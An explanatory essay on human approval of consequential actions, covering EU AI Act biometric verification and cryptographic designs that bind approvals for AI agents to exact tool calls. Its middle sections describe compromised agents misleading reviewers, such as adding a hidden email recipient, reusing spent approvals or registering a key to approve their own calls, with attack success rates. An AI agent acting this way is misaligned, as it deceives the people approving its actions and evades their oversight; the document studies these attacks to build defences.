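The AI Act's rule concerns remote biometric identification. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 17* defines such a system as one that uses AI to identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. The European Commission gives the example of a system that compares a picture from a surveillance camera with indexed pictures from the internet. A face scanner that people must step in front of to enter a stadium doesn't count, because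 they take an active part.

Article 14(5) forbids the deployer (the organisation using the system) to act or make a decision based on an identification until at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The wording, as reproduced by the compliance firm Blue Note Logic, also requires both people to have the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act's preamble allows one of them to be the person operating the system, and accepts an automatic log entry as a record of their checks. This independence is fairly weak, because the operator who chose the image and ran the search can supply one of the two confirmations.

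The requirement has a wide exception. It doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. Remote identification is most likely to lead to somebody losing their liberty in these fields, so the protection depends heavily on what each country decides.

Article 12(3) lists what the system's log must record, at a minimum:

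- the date and time at which each use began and ended;
- the reference database that the system searched;
- the input data that led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

The logs required by Article 12(3) would let an investigator find out who checked a match and which image they started from. But the required list doesn't include the database entry that the system matched, what each person decided and when, the version of the model, or the action that followed. A careful designer may still record the model version because of a more general duty to log events that point to risks or substantial modifications.

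### Authorisation for the search itself

Police may also need permission to run a search at all. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's ban on live identification applies only when a system performs remote biometric identification in real time, in a publicly accessible space and for law enforcement purposes.

The exceptions to the ban listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* include preventing a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, searching for suspects in listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years, and looking for missing people and victims of certain crimes. A court or an independent administrative authority must authorise each use beforehand and limit its duration, area and targets to what is strictly necessary. In an urgent case, the police can start first but must request authorisation within 24 hours. If authorisation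 is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data and the results.

Under Article 26, police who search recorded material for a particular suspect or convicted person must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours, and each use must be limited to what is strictly necessary for investigating a specific offence. They don't need authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect if they rely on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence.

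These authorisations are more like standing approvals than payment codes, because they set limits within which the police may run more than one search. In urgent cases, the police may also use the system before the court has authorised its use. If the court then refuses, deleting the results partly makes up for this, but it can't undo an arrest.

The rules apply from different dates. Article 5's ban and its exceptions have applied since 2 February 2025, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The rules on logs, two-person confirmation and the 48-hour limit were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. The rules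 now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics among the fields affected.

Cuatrecasas also mentions a grace period for older systems. Under the Act's original wording, the high-risk rules applied to a system already on the market only if its design later changed significantly, except that systems meant for public authorities had to comply by August 2030 in any case. A model update might therefore bring an older system under the rules sooner.

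### The same search, run again

Suppose a man robs a pharmacy in March 2028, in a country that applies the two-person requirement to its police. An officer takes a still from the shop's camera and searches a database of custody photographs. The system returns a man called Keller. Two officers, Costa and Horak, separately compare the still with Keller's photograph, and both confirm the match. When a colleague runs the search again the next day, the case file already contains a valid confirmation.

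If the new search returns somebody else, say a man called Lang, the police can't use the old confirmation against him. Article 14(5) requires two people to have confirmed "that identification", and Costa and Horak confirmed the identification of Keller. This is the only reuse the wording plainly excludes. Everything below is inference, because the article doesn't define where one identification ends and another begins.

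The colleague uses a new image, from a camera at a nearby bus stop, and the system returns Keller again. Costa and Horak confirmed that the man in the pharmacy was Keller, but they have never seen this image, and the man at the bus stop may be someone else. The better reading is that this is a new identification that needs two new checks. The log has to record the image that led to each match, so software could compare the digests of the two images and reject the old confirmation.

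*A new database.* The colleague uses the original still, but the police have added 5,000 photographs overnight. If the system returns the same photograph of Keller, the officers have already compared these two pictures, and it's hard to see what comparing them again would add. But the new photographs might include a man who looks even more like the robber, and seeing him might have made either officer hesitate. The Act leaves the designer to decide, and it doesn't specify whether the log should identify the database by name or by version. If the entry is just "custody photographs", nobody could tell the two searches apart. A designer who wants to detect the difference needs a version or digest of the database and a digest of the photograph that the officers compared with the still.

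The supplier may update the model while the image and the database stay the same. If the new version also returns Keller, whether the old confirmation should stand depends on how the officers reached it. The model had no part in their judgment if they only compared the two faces. But a high similarity score may have swayed them, and the new version may give a lower one. The minimum log can't distinguish these cases, but a system that records the model version and what the officers saw on their screens could.

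It is more troubling if the updated system no longer returns Keller at all. Nothing in Article 14(5) cancels the earlier confirmation, which has no expiry and doesn't depend on later results. The police could say they are acting on the first identification, which two people confirmed. Keller's lawyer would want to know about the second search. A designer could have the system suspend a confirmation whenever a later search contradicts it and send both results back to the officers.

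Even without another search, the confirmation can support several actions. The police could arrest Keller on Monday and search his flat on Thursday, and Article 14(5) wouldn't require Costa and Horak to look again. Under payment law, each action would need its own code. The difference makes some sense, since a payment is finished once the bank has made it, while the identity of the man in the pharmacy doesn't change between Monday and Thursday. But the officers were asked only whether two pictures show the same man, and they may have been less careful than if they had known that an arrest would follow. Article 26 provides some protection by forbidding police to take a decision with an adverse legal effect on a person based solely on the system's output, so they should have other evidence besides the match.

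The police may also need a court's permission to run the search again, even if they didn't need it the first time. They ran the first search to identify an unknown robber, which fits the exemption for initial identification. Once Keller is a suspect, searching other recordings to trace his movements looks like a targeted search for a particular person, for which the police must get authorisation beforehand or request it within 48 hours. Both searches could use the same software, database and even image, so a system can apply the rule only if somebody records the purpose of each search. That purpose isn't among the log fields in Article 12(3) either.

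## The view that each approval should cover one exact action

The strictest view holds that an approval should specify the whole action, including every argument, and that the system should carry out that action at most once. This goes further than payment law, where a code is good for one payment. Some approvals cover more than one action. For example, two officers' confirmation of a match can support both an arrest and a search.

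This view is based on the fact that an executor can't detect a change in anything the approval left out, so the system can use the approval for any action that differs only in those details. A designer could try to predict which fields will matter, but would have to be right every time. An approval that covers every argument fits only one action, so the designer doesn't have to make that prediction.

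The executor also never has to judge whether a difference is harmless, which makes the rule unusually easy to implement, test and prove things about. Kodathala and colleagues do all three in *Approve What, Exactly?* In their account, an approval protects people only if it commits to exactly what the executor will do and a compromised agent cannot produce it. A compromised agent is one that an attacker, or hostile text it has read, has turned against its user.

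### From tool call to signature

Their design, Agent Step-Up, is a gateway that runs on a different computer from the agent. The gateway holds the credentials for mail servers, payment services and the like, so the agent can reach them only through it. If Novak's company used it for the Brandt Paper payment, it would work like this:

1. The agent sends the gateway a call to the payment tool, with all its arguments. It may add an explanation in its own words.
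2. The gateway rewrites the call in canonical form, one agreed way of writing an action, so that equivalent requests come out identical. This description contains the tool, the kind of effect, every argument and its type, every recipient or other target, the user, the session, the agent, and the issue and expiry times. It leaves out the agent's explanation.
3. The gateway computes the digest of the description and consults its policy, which may allow the call, deny it or require approval. If the policy requires approval, the gateway stores the description and gives the agent only an identifier.
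4. Novak opens a page that the gateway sends straight to her phone. It shows a card that the gateway has made from the stored description.
5. If she agrees, her phone signs with a passkey, a secret key that stays on the device and that she unlocks with, say, a fingerprint. The gateway checks the signature and keeps it as a receipt.
6. The agent repeats its request with the identifier. The gateway changes the approval from "approved" to "consumed" in a single step that nothing can interrupt, and then carries out the description it stored.

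The gateway pays using the arguments it stored, so the agent cannot supply them again. If the agent sends arguments anyway and their digest differs from the approved one, the gateway refuses to pay.

The phone signs a digest *c* computed from five fields:

*c* = H(tag, *h*, id, *n*, *g*)

- The tag is a fixed label for Agent Step-Up approvals, which keeps a signature made for another purpose from passing as one.
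- *h* is the digest of the description.
- The id is the identifier of this approval.
- *n* is a nonce.
- *g* is the digest of a standing approval if Novak has ticked a box to allow similar calls, and is otherwise empty.

The gateway writes the five values as a labelled record before computing the digest H. If it ran them together, the end of one field could look like the start of the next, and two different sets of values could produce the same digest. The signature also covers the recipient, session and expiry, because they are in the description that *h* represents. But the listed contents of that description do not include a policy version, so comparing digests would not show whether the company had changed its rules while the approval was waiting.

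Kodathala and colleagues define three properties that these steps should ensure. *Effect binding* means that any action run under an approval has the same digest as the one in the approval, and that the person's signature covers a value that includes that digest. *Single use* means that each approval has a nonce and an expiry, that the executor uses it up in one indivisible step, and that it causes at most one execution. This limit applies to each approval record, so it does not cover a system that issues a new record for a decision it has already acted on. *Trusted rendering* concerns what the reviewer sees.

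### What the reviewer sees

A passkey signs whatever value the page sends it, without displaying that value. Novak therefore knows only what the page shows her, and in many agent systems the agent writes that text. She could then sign the correct digest while believing she is approving a different payment.

Under trusted rendering, trusted code computes everything on the card from the stored description, except for one area labelled as the agent's explanation. Two different descriptions must also never produce the same card. To ensure this, Agent Step-Up requires the card to show each value with its type, make invisible characters visible, and separate the argument names the agent chose from the gateway's own labels. The title lists every recipient, account and file location. The agent's explanation is collapsed under a warning that it may be false.

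These rules reduce but do not remove the problem that arose with batch payments, where a digest covers more than anyone has read. The card shortens long values and adds a warning and a button to expand them, but Novak sees the full values only after pressing the button.

In one comparison, attacks succeeded more often when the reviewer saw only part of the action. The gateway tied the approval to every argument but showed the reviewer only the payee and amount, as banks often do. On a set of benchmark tasks, 20 percent of attacks succeeded, compared with 6 percent when the reviewer saw the full card. The reviewer was simulated and overlooked some differences, and the agent described its actions truthfully. Payee and amount are also a poor summary of an email, which has no amount and may be harmful because of its body or an extra recipient.

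### The proof and its three assumptions

To check the design, Kodathala and colleagues modelled it in Tamarin, a program that looks for attacks on a protocol across any number of sessions. They treated the agent as fully hostile, able to choose every call and every word of explanation, see each signature and everything the gateway returns to it, and send the gateway any message.

They used Tamarin to check 53 lemmas, or formal statements, about Agent Step-Up and six weaker designs, and every verdict was the one they expected. They expected many of the statements to be false, so the results do not amount to 53 guarantees. For Agent Step-Up, Tamarin proved that every executed call is one the person approved earlier, that each approval identifier leads to at most one execution, and that an outsider with the person's public key can verify what her device signed.

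The proof that the person approved the call needs three assumptions. Kodathala and colleagues removed them one at a time, and each time Tamarin found an attack.

| Assumption | What can happen without it | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| The person decides from the trusted part of the card, not from the agent's explanation | She approves a payment because of a false description | Her signature covers the digest of the real payment |
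| Only the person can register her first device | The agent registers a key in her name and approves its own calls | Each approval still works only once |
| The page that asks for the signature shows the card that belongs to it | She sees one action and signs another | The receipt shows correctly which digest her device signed |

The weaker designs help show what each part of the protocol contributes. An approval that doesn't name the call can still be single-use, but it satisfies neither statement about binding. Removing the step that uses up the approval breaks only single use. If the agent writes the card, the signature is still tied to the real call, but the person may have thought she was approving something else.

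The model omits nonces and expiry times because a new approval identifier does the same job there. It also doesn't cover free text that a standing approval leaves open. The assumption about how the person decides differs from the other two because no protocol can make Novak read the card, whereas engineers can control who registers a device and which server sends the page.

### Bound and unbound approvals in tests

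Kodathala and colleagues then ran 27,108 trials of 28 scripted situations, each with a compromised agent that misbehaves in one particular way. They tested nine versions of the gateway, from no approval to the full design, and judged the outcome from the simulated accounts and mailboxes, not from the agent's report. Simulated reviewers made the approval decisions.

In four of these situations, the problem arises after a correct approval. The agent changes the arguments, reuses a spent approval, applies a standing approval to a new recipient, or changes where a file link in the approved call leads. These actions succeeded every time when the approval covered a run or a session rather than a particular call, and never succeeded with Agent Step-Up.

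This result follows almost directly from the designs, as the paper acknowledges, so it is less impressive than it sounds. The trials mainly confirm that the software behaves as the proof implies. They are still good evidence for this view's central claim that naming the action removes this kind of reuse rather than just making it rarer.

Binding an approval to one exact action doesn't stop an agent from misleading the reviewer beforehand. To test this, Kodathala and colleagues used AgentDojo, a public benchmark of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks that includes hostile text meant to divert the agent. In 609 pairings of a task with an attack, the agent requested the attacker's action while claiming to do what the user had asked. The attacks succeeded 54 percent of the time with a card written by the agent and 3 percent of the time with the gateway's card. The remaining successes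 with the gateway's card all came from actions that the policy allowed without any approval.

Those figures are a best case because they assume a reviewer who compares the whole card with a correct version and never misses anything. For a simulated reviewer who believes the agent's explanation whenever it is on the screen, the gateway's card made no difference, and 54 percent of the attacks still succeeded. Removing the explanation from the card cut this to 5 percent. A designer who isn't sure how carefully reviewers read should probably leave the explanation off.

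The card mattered more than the phone. In one version of the gateway, trusted code showed the same card on the agent's own computer, without a second device or a signature. Its results matched those of the phone version in 137 of 140 combinations of situation and simulated reviewer, and in every AgentDojo comparison. The three exceptions arose because this version didn't offer a standing approval. The second device therefore added nothing measurable, which isn't surprising because none of the tests tampered with the computer's display. The argument for a phone is that software that has taken over the computer could also control a confirmation shown there, and that a signature from a separate device can give an outsider convincing evidence of the approval.

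### Fifteen language models as reviewers

Some agent products already send approval requests to a language model instead of a person. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 current models from nine vendors on 23 requests that a reviewer should refuse and 11 harmless ones that looked slightly odd. Each model saw every request in three forms: the agent's description alone, the gateway's card with the agent's explanation, and the card without the explanation. Each model answered each form four times, once at the most predictable setting and three times with some randomness, for a total of 6,120 decisions.

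In one case, the user asks the agent to email a report to their boss. The agent prepares the email but adds a hidden second recipient and mentions only the boss in its description. All 15 models approved the email based on the description but refused it when they saw the card, which names both recipients in its title.

The models caught 30 percent of the requests that deserved refusal when they read the agent's description, and 98 percent when they read the card. Every model improved, and the worst went from 13 percent to 90 percent. Unlike the simulated reviewer who trusted the agent, the models were hardly affected by the explanation on the card. Removing it changed at most two of any model's 34 decisions.

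The increase from 30 to 98 percent came mostly from the extra information on the card, not from the reviewers' skill. Some descriptions left out the harmful part, and one description of a harmful request was identical to that of a harmless one, so no reviewer could have told the two apart from the descriptions alone. When a suspicious web address with a look-alike letter appeared in the description, the models caught it 96 percent of the time even without the card. With the card, their lowest rate was 88 percent, in cases where the agent had replaced a value with another plausible one. The card showed the new value, but the reviewer still had to notice that it was wrong.

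The card also led the models to refuse 16 percent of the harmless requests, while they refused none when given the description. Most of these refusals came from placeholders that Kodathala and colleagues had put in the bodies of emails and uploads to avoid using real content. The placeholders appeared on the card but not in the description. The models gave the placeholder as the reason for 88 of the 103 mistaken refusals. Without those 88, the rate would have been about 2 percent. The placeholders can't explain the catch rate, which would still be 92 percent if every correct refusal that mentioned one counted as a miss.

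No human subjects took part in any of this work. The simulated reviewers' error rates are assumptions, and the results from language models do not show how people would behave. It remains unknown how often Novak would spot a changed account number on a card, particularly the fortieth card of the day. Kodathala and colleagues, of the company Sports Vision AI, also designed both the defence and the attacks on it. Their scripted agent uses one technique in each situation, and a more persistent agent might find weaknesses they did not anticipate. They did publish several results that count against their design, including that limits on repeated requests only partly stopped an agent that kept asking.

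### Microsoft's design and SUDP

Other groups have arrived at much the same mechanism. Microsoft's version is part of a free collection of software for controlling agents. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* describes the collection as including approval workflows that can require several approvers. The project accepted its action-bound approval design in June 2026 as ADR 0030, an architecture decision record, which is a short document explaining a design choice.

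Kodathala and colleagues ran the code for ADR 0030 and report that it ties an approval to a digest of the whole action, uses up the approval at execution and blocks the action if any check fails. It was the strongest outside design they tested. Actions that had been changed or given an extra field failed the comparison, and an approval worked only once.

They did find that Microsoft's code writes decimal numbers as Python does, not as the standard for canonical form prescribes. A checking program in another language would therefore compute a different digest for three of five sample numbers. This mistake leads to a wrong refusal rather than a wrong payment, but it shows that an exact comparison can fail because of number formatting alone.

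ADR 0030 covers binding and single use but not trusted rendering, where most of the failures in the tests occurred. It doesn't require the approver's device to sign the action, and it leaves the display to the application. It also doesn't allow a language model's output to count as a human approval. Microsoft's *ADR 0004* (2026) similarly requires the policy check to follow fixed rules, because a model's answer may vary with the wording of the prompt.

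Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, address a different risk. An agent that works with an online service usually holds a password or access key, and anyone who takes control of the agent can keep using that key. Under their Secret-Use Delegation Protocol, a separate component called the custodian keeps the secret and uses it for the agent, one authorized operation at a time.

An operation *o* has three parts. The first states what to do, to which object and within what limits. The second names who may use the approval and, if a secret is to leave the custodian, who may receive it. The third sets the expiry and the permitted number of uses. For each request the custodian issues a single-use random token *r*, and the approver's device signs

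*β* = H(label, *r*, H(*o*)).

If anyone changes *o* after the signature, the custodian computes a different *β* and the signature doesn't verify.

When the approver's device signs, it also produces a key that the custodian needs to decrypt its stored secrets, and sends the key with the signature. The custodian in SUDP therefore can't read the stored credentials without the approver's device, so a thief who copied its storage would get nothing usable. In Agent Step-Up, the gateway already has the credentials and checks a record of the approval before using them.

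In SUDP, the custodian uses up *r* before it runs the other checks, and *r* stays used if one of them fails. This prevents a second try with the same token, but it also means the approver must sign again even if the request had only a trivial fault.

The protocol is less strict about how many actions one approval can cover. An approval can allow unlimited uses, which Yu and colleagues intend for low-risk repeated operations such as reading an inbox. One signature can also cover an ordered list of operations, provided the approver sees the whole list as a single decision.

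Yu and colleagues prove six security properties under standard cryptographic assumptions. A seventh, keeping the secret from anyone who can read the custodian's memory, requires special hardware. The proofs are on paper and have not had the kind of machine check that Agent Step-Up has had. They also depend on two familiar conditions: the approver's device must display the operation completely and accurately, and nothing that affects what the approver authorized may be introduced between approval and execution.

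### Drafts for receipts and digests

Several people have proposed common formats that would let an auditor or business partner check an approval made in somebody else's system. They published the proposals as Internet-Drafts, which are working documents hosted by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a body that develops technical standards for the internet. A draft lasts at most six months unless renewed, and the IETF allows people to cite it only as work in progress. These drafts are individual proposals, not standards, and each author works for a company in the field.

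The most detailed is by Schrock (2026), in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*. Its example is a transfer of 2.4 million dollars that needs two approvers within fifteen minutes. Each approver signs a record with these contents, among others:

- the digest of the action;
- the name and digest of the policy;
- the agent that asked, and the approver;
- the system that will evaluate the approval;
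- a nonce for this signature;
- a random value shared by all the signatures for this attempt;
- the issue and expiry times;
- optionally, a digest of what the approver's screen displayed.

The shared random value prevents signatures from separate attempts from being combined, a problem that arises only with several approvers. Suppose one manager signs a transfer request on Monday and the attempt lapses, then another manager signs a new request for the same transfer on Tuesday. Each signature is real and covers the right action, but the two managers never approved the same attempt. Because the two requests have different random values, the executor can reject the combination.

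Schrock also fills the gap that Agent Step-Up leaves around policy. An approval under one policy digest can't satisfy a requirement under another, even if the policy's name is the same. Schrock is also more careful about who controls the list of approvers' keys. A company that runs the approval service can't forge a manager's signature, but if it also controls the list, it could register its own key under her name. The approvers' own organization must therefore sign the list.

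It is hard to prove to an outsider that an approval was used only once. The July version of the draft, *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), said that someone offline could confirm that a person had approved an action "exactly once". The August version, by Schrock, withdraws this claim. A receipt can show that one system recorded the approval as used, but not that no other system used it too. The same problem arose with the two Ethereum ledgers.

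The IETF's site lists Schrock's proposal as an individual draft that no IETF group has adopted. Schrock's employer, EMILIA Protocol, has a commercial interest in the idea, because its *Agent Governance Pack* offers companies pilot projects built on signatures tied to exact actions. The proposal's account of the gaps in older methods is therefore partly a sales argument, though that is no reason to reject the design. The August version is also restrained, which counts in its favour.

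*The NOA Action Digest*, a draft by Toraman (2026) of the software company NordenSoft, proposes a narrower measure, a digest of ten fields for matching an approval with a later event in another system, such as a payment. The digest covers the approval record, the action's parameters and a nonce for each attempt, so a retry gets a different digest. Toraman stresses that a match shows only that two records concern the same authorized action, not that anybody carried it out. Toraman also acknowledges a weakness in the draft's sample software, which keeps a signing key inside the process that the signed permissions should protect.

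*OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, 2026) lets the service that holds the data or money require approval for a particular operation, so the agent doesn't decide when to ask. Rosomakho works for Zscaler, which sells network security. The May version of the draft was due to expire in November.

### Whether the action is still a good idea

When the warehouse reports that Brandt's paper never arrived, the payment still matches Novak's approval, so every design described here would let it go ahead unless she withdraws the approval in time. Exact binding guarantees that the payment matches what she approved, but she would no longer approve it now that the paper is known to be missing.

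As Toraman writes, signatures "authenticate authorship, never wisdom". The draft adds that individually harmless actions can combine into a result that no approver wanted. Novak might approve five payments that are each correct but together leave too little for Friday's wages. Five exact approvals would not reveal this, because each covers only one payment.

Supporters can answer that they never claimed otherwise. Kodathala and colleagues exclude cases where a person knowingly approves a harmful action that the card displays truthfully. On this account, binding establishes whether the executor is about to do what the person approved, and something else has to establish whether it should. The University of Texas at Austin slides make the same distinction by including a separate check of the facts. This answer is fair, but supporters who give it concede that exact binding alone is not enough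 for any approval that has to wait.

A short expiry would not have helped, because Novak got the warehouse's news only three minutes before the payment. SUDP's tokens last for minutes, and Schrock's example allows fifteen.

The more ambitious reply is to put the relevant facts into the approval. Schrock, for example, allows an approval to record when someone last saw valid evidence that the agent was entitled to act for its principal. If the system relying on the approval has set a maximum age for that evidence, it must reject anything older or undated. The company could add delivery status in the same way and have the executor look it up before paying.

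This would have stopped the payment only if somebody had foreseen that a missing delivery would matter. A designer can cover every argument of a call without guessing which one will cause trouble, because the arguments form a complete list. The facts that make a payment sensible can't be fully listed, so the designer would have to guess which ones to include, and exact binding was supposed to remove that guesswork.

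## The view that the decision itself should be used up, not only its token

Exact binding limits how often a system can use one approval record, but it doesn't stop the system from making a second record of the same decision. After a customer confirms one payment, the system could then send two, each with a valid approval. A stricter approach limits the uses of the decision itself, however many records or tokens a system makes from it. Xu and colleagues argue for this in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, published in August 2026.

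### Two tokens for one transfer

Suppose a customer confirms a transfer of $500. The system issues a single-use token, *z*₁, a piece of data that lets its holder make this transfer once. The agent presents the token, the bank sends the money, and the system marks *z*₁ as spent. The bank's acknowledgement then gets lost, so the agent asks for permission to make the same transfer again. The system has recorded only that *z*₁ is spent, which doesn't block a request for a new token. It issues *z*₂ based on the same confirmation, and the bank sends another $500.

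Every check on *z*₂ succeeds. The digest matches the transfer the customer saw, the nonce is new and the token hasn't expired. Yet the system has used one decision twice, with a different token each time. Xu and colleagues call this semantic replay, meaning that a system issues, admits or carries out an authorization more often than the person allowed, even though each token works only once.

A register of used tokens can't prevent this, because nothing in it connects *z*₂ with *z*₁. The issuer needs a lasting record of what the person approved, on which occasion, and how many uses remain. Xu and colleagues list seven ways an authorization can be overspent or misused, and tracking tokens stops only one, the second use of an old token.

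### How to identify a decision

To count the uses of a decision, a system has to recognise it when it comes up again. Xu and colleagues first define the identity of an action:

*σ*(*c*, *γ*) = (*P*ᵤ, *h*ₒ, *h*ₐ, *R*)

Here *c* is the agent's proposed call, and *γ* is the trusted information the system uses to judge it, such as the user's task and the company's policy. *P*ᵤ is the user, *h*ₒ and *h*ₐ are digests of the operation and its complete arguments, and *R* is the resource the operation acts on. For the transfer, *P*ᵤ is the customer, *h*ₒ is the digest of "bank transfer", *h*ₐ is the digest of the $500 amount and the recipient's details, and *R* is the customer's account.

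The execution context is separate:

*χ* = (*P*ₑ, *S*, *T*, *v*ₚ, *v*ₛ)

*P*ₑ is the agent or worker that may carry out the action, *S* the session, *T* the task, *v*ₚ the policy version and *v*ₛ the version of the tool's formal description. These fields restrict who may use the authorization and where, but changing them doesn't create a new authorization. If the session were part of the action's identity, an agent that restarted in a new session would appear to be requesting a new action, and the count would start again. When the context changes, the system must update or narrow the existing record, or ask the person again.

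The authorization instance combines the action with the occasion:

*α* = (*σ*, *e*ᵤ, *b*)

The confirmation event, *e*ᵤ, is an authenticated record that this user confirmed this action on this occasion. The budget, *b*, is the number of times the action may happen, which is 1 for the transfer. Neither token, *z*₁ or *z*₂, appears in the formula because both represent the same *α*.

Xu and colleagues then set three limits, which must hold however the system runs:

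- *N*(issue) ≤ *b*: the system never makes more than *b* uses available.
- *N*(admit) ≤ *b*: it never lets more than *b* uses begin.
- *N*(effect) ≤ *b*: the action never happens in the outside world more than *b* times.

The first limit rules out *z*₂. The second is needed because several workers could start on the one use the system issued. The third is needed because a single admitted use could still reach the bank twice.

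### Issued, Prepared and Committed

Xu and colleagues built CapLease to enforce these limits. It runs after a separate component has decided to allow the action. It keeps a ledger with one record for each decision and one slot for each permitted use. The ledger rejects a second record with the same *σ* and *e*ᵤ, so when the agent asks again after the lost acknowledgement, the issuer returns the existing record instead of creating *z*₂. The agent receives a manifest, which is an authenticated copy of what the record permits.

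A slot begins as Issued. Before using it, the executor checks the manifest, the action, the validity period, the policy version and the identity of whoever is asking. The ledger then changes the slot to Prepared in one indivisible step and computes an idempotency key:

*k* = H(*ν*, *j*, tool)

H is the digest function, *ν* is the record's permanent identifier and *j* is the slot number. The executor sends the transfer to the bank with *k* attached. When the bank returns a receipt with the same *k*, the ledger changes the slot to Committed.

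The middle state, "prepared", means that the payment has begun and may or may not have finished. It covers a crash between marking an approval as used and paying, which a register with only "unused" and "used" handles badly. If the executor finds the slot in this state after a restart, it sends the same transfer with the same *k*, without having to check whether the bank has already made it. If the bank has, it recognises the key and returns the first result. If the request never arrived, the bank makes the transfer now.

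*Agenra* (2026) takes the opposite approach in its language for agent permissions, where a permit stays spent even if the tool fails, so another attempt requires a new approval. This is simpler and prevents two payments on one permit, but the customer gets a new approval request after every network fault.

If two workers ask for the slot at once, the ledger lets only one change the slot to Prepared. If an agent delegates the transfer to a helper, the system creates a child context under the same authorization. The child can have a narrower scope, a smaller budget or an earlier expiry, but it can't change the action or the confirmation. Creating the child uses or reserves part of the parent's budget, so the agent and its helper can't each send $500.

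Revocation goes through the same ledger. If the customer withdraws her approval while the slot is still Issued, the slot becomes Revoked and the transfer can't start. If the executor has already prepared the slot, she can no longer stop the transfer, and recovery continues with the existing key. This could surprise her, because if the executor prepares the slot at noon, crashes before contacting the bank and restarts at two, withdrawing her approval at one won't stop the payment, even though no money had moved by then.

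The service may not be able to stop it either. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes services that check authority when they accept a request from those that check it when the effect occurs. With the first kind, withdrawing authority later doesn't affect a request already accepted.

### Why the ledger needs the bank's help

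The ledger can enforce the limits on issues and admissions by itself because both happen inside the system, but it can't enforce the limit on effects. While the acknowledgement is missing, the slot is marked Prepared whether or not the bank has paid. Without a key that the bank recognises, trying again could cause a second payment, and giving up might mean the payment is never made.

Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that checking the account first and resending only if the transfer isn't there can't always work. When the agent hears nothing, the request may have been lost, or it may still be on its way and arrive after the agent has finished checking. The account looks the same in both cases until the request arrives. An agent that always completes the task in the first case must resend at some point, so it will also resend in the second, and both requests will take effect.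 Waiting solves this only if the service guarantees a maximum delay. *RetryBench* (2026) adds a third possibility, that the action has finished but the search doesn't show it yet.

An idempotency key removes the need to guess. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025), a draft standard that expired in April 2026, describes how a service should handle one. The service processes the first request normally. If the same request arrives again, the service returns the stored result, or reports a conflict if the first is still in progress. It rejects a reused key if the request's contents have changed. A delayed request and its retry carry the same key, so only one of them can take effect.

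Xu and colleagues tested CapLease with a service that ignored the key. Duplicates appeared when a failure occurred after the effect but before the receipt. In *Guarded Commits*, Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) describe a separate design with much the same arrangement. They derive the key from the digest of the approval record, and acknowledge that whether the outside effect happens only once depends on how the receiving service handles keys.

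The key must be the same on every attempt. *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, warns that a key generated at the moment of retry doesn't prevent duplicates. In Li's tests of delayed requests, both retries that used a new key invented by the agent caused duplicates, while none that reused the original key did. CapLease avoids this by computing the key from the ledger, so the agent doesn't choose it.

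The service must also keep the key for long enough. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (Sharma, 2026) studies payment systems that reprocess recent orders after an outage. If the outage lasts longer than the provider keeps the key, the provider treats the repeated charge as new. Sharma's checker examined 630 generated configurations and produced 335 runnable scenarios from the defects it found, 245 of which charged a customer twice. In a matched test with a provider that never deleted the key, the second charge did not occur. A tester who simulated only five-minute outages would have found 15 percent of the defects that depend on timing.

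CapLease is also vulnerable to this. Its ledger could keep a slot in the Prepared state from Friday evening to Monday morning, while the bank keeps the key for only 24 hours. Under Zhu and colleagues' rule, an expired key does not justify a retry, so the executor would have to establish what happened on Friday some other way.

Even a system that stores its idempotency keys can save them at the wrong moment. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a service that logs policy decisions but saves the idempotency record and the log entry in separate transactions. From a reading of the code, a lost commit acknowledgement would release the key, and a retry would then log the same call twice. The remedy is to save both in one transaction. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) applies the same principle to actions inside a system's own database, saving the approval's identifier and the action's effect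 together. A duplicate request waits for the first to finish and then receives the stored receipt. This method does not extend to actions such as bank payments, because a bank will not let a customer's software write to the bank's database.

For services that don't accept keys, one fallback, which appears in AWS sample code, is to attempt a card charge at most once and turn off retries. The system in *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) instead keeps the permitted use reserved while the outcome is unknown. It allows a replacement only when the provider has certified that the first request had no effect and will be rejected if it arrives late. In 30 trials in the test mode of Stripe, a payment company, the system cancelled the first payment, Stripe refused a later attempt to confirm it, and one replacement went through. If a provider can't give these assurances, the customer's approval stays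 reserved until someone finds out what happened.

Tong and colleagues also identify a gap in designs like CapLease. If a system abandons one request and issues a replacement with a different key, the provider cannot detect that only one of them should succeed.

### How often agents ask again

In their 10,152 agent runs with uncertain outcomes, Xu and colleagues tried each combination of model family, action and interruption three times. The agents made an equivalent second request in 4,036 runs, or 39.8 percent.

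| What interrupted the action | Runs with an equivalent second request |
|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 58% |
| Timeout | 46% |
| Ambiguous result | 31% |
| Delegation or restart | 24% |

The rate of repeated requests ranged from 36 to 44 percent across the three model families. A repeated request becomes a second payment when the system issues a new token, and the version that tracked only tokens did so every time.

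Newer models handle some interruptions better. In September 2026, Li ran nine recent models through 25,930 simulated tasks and counted actual duplicates in the services' records. When told to do everything exactly once, six leading models duplicated an action after a lost acknowledgement in only 0.5 percent of runs, because they checked before retrying. Lost acknowledgements produced the most repeat requests in Xu and colleagues' study, although the two studies' percentages measure different things.

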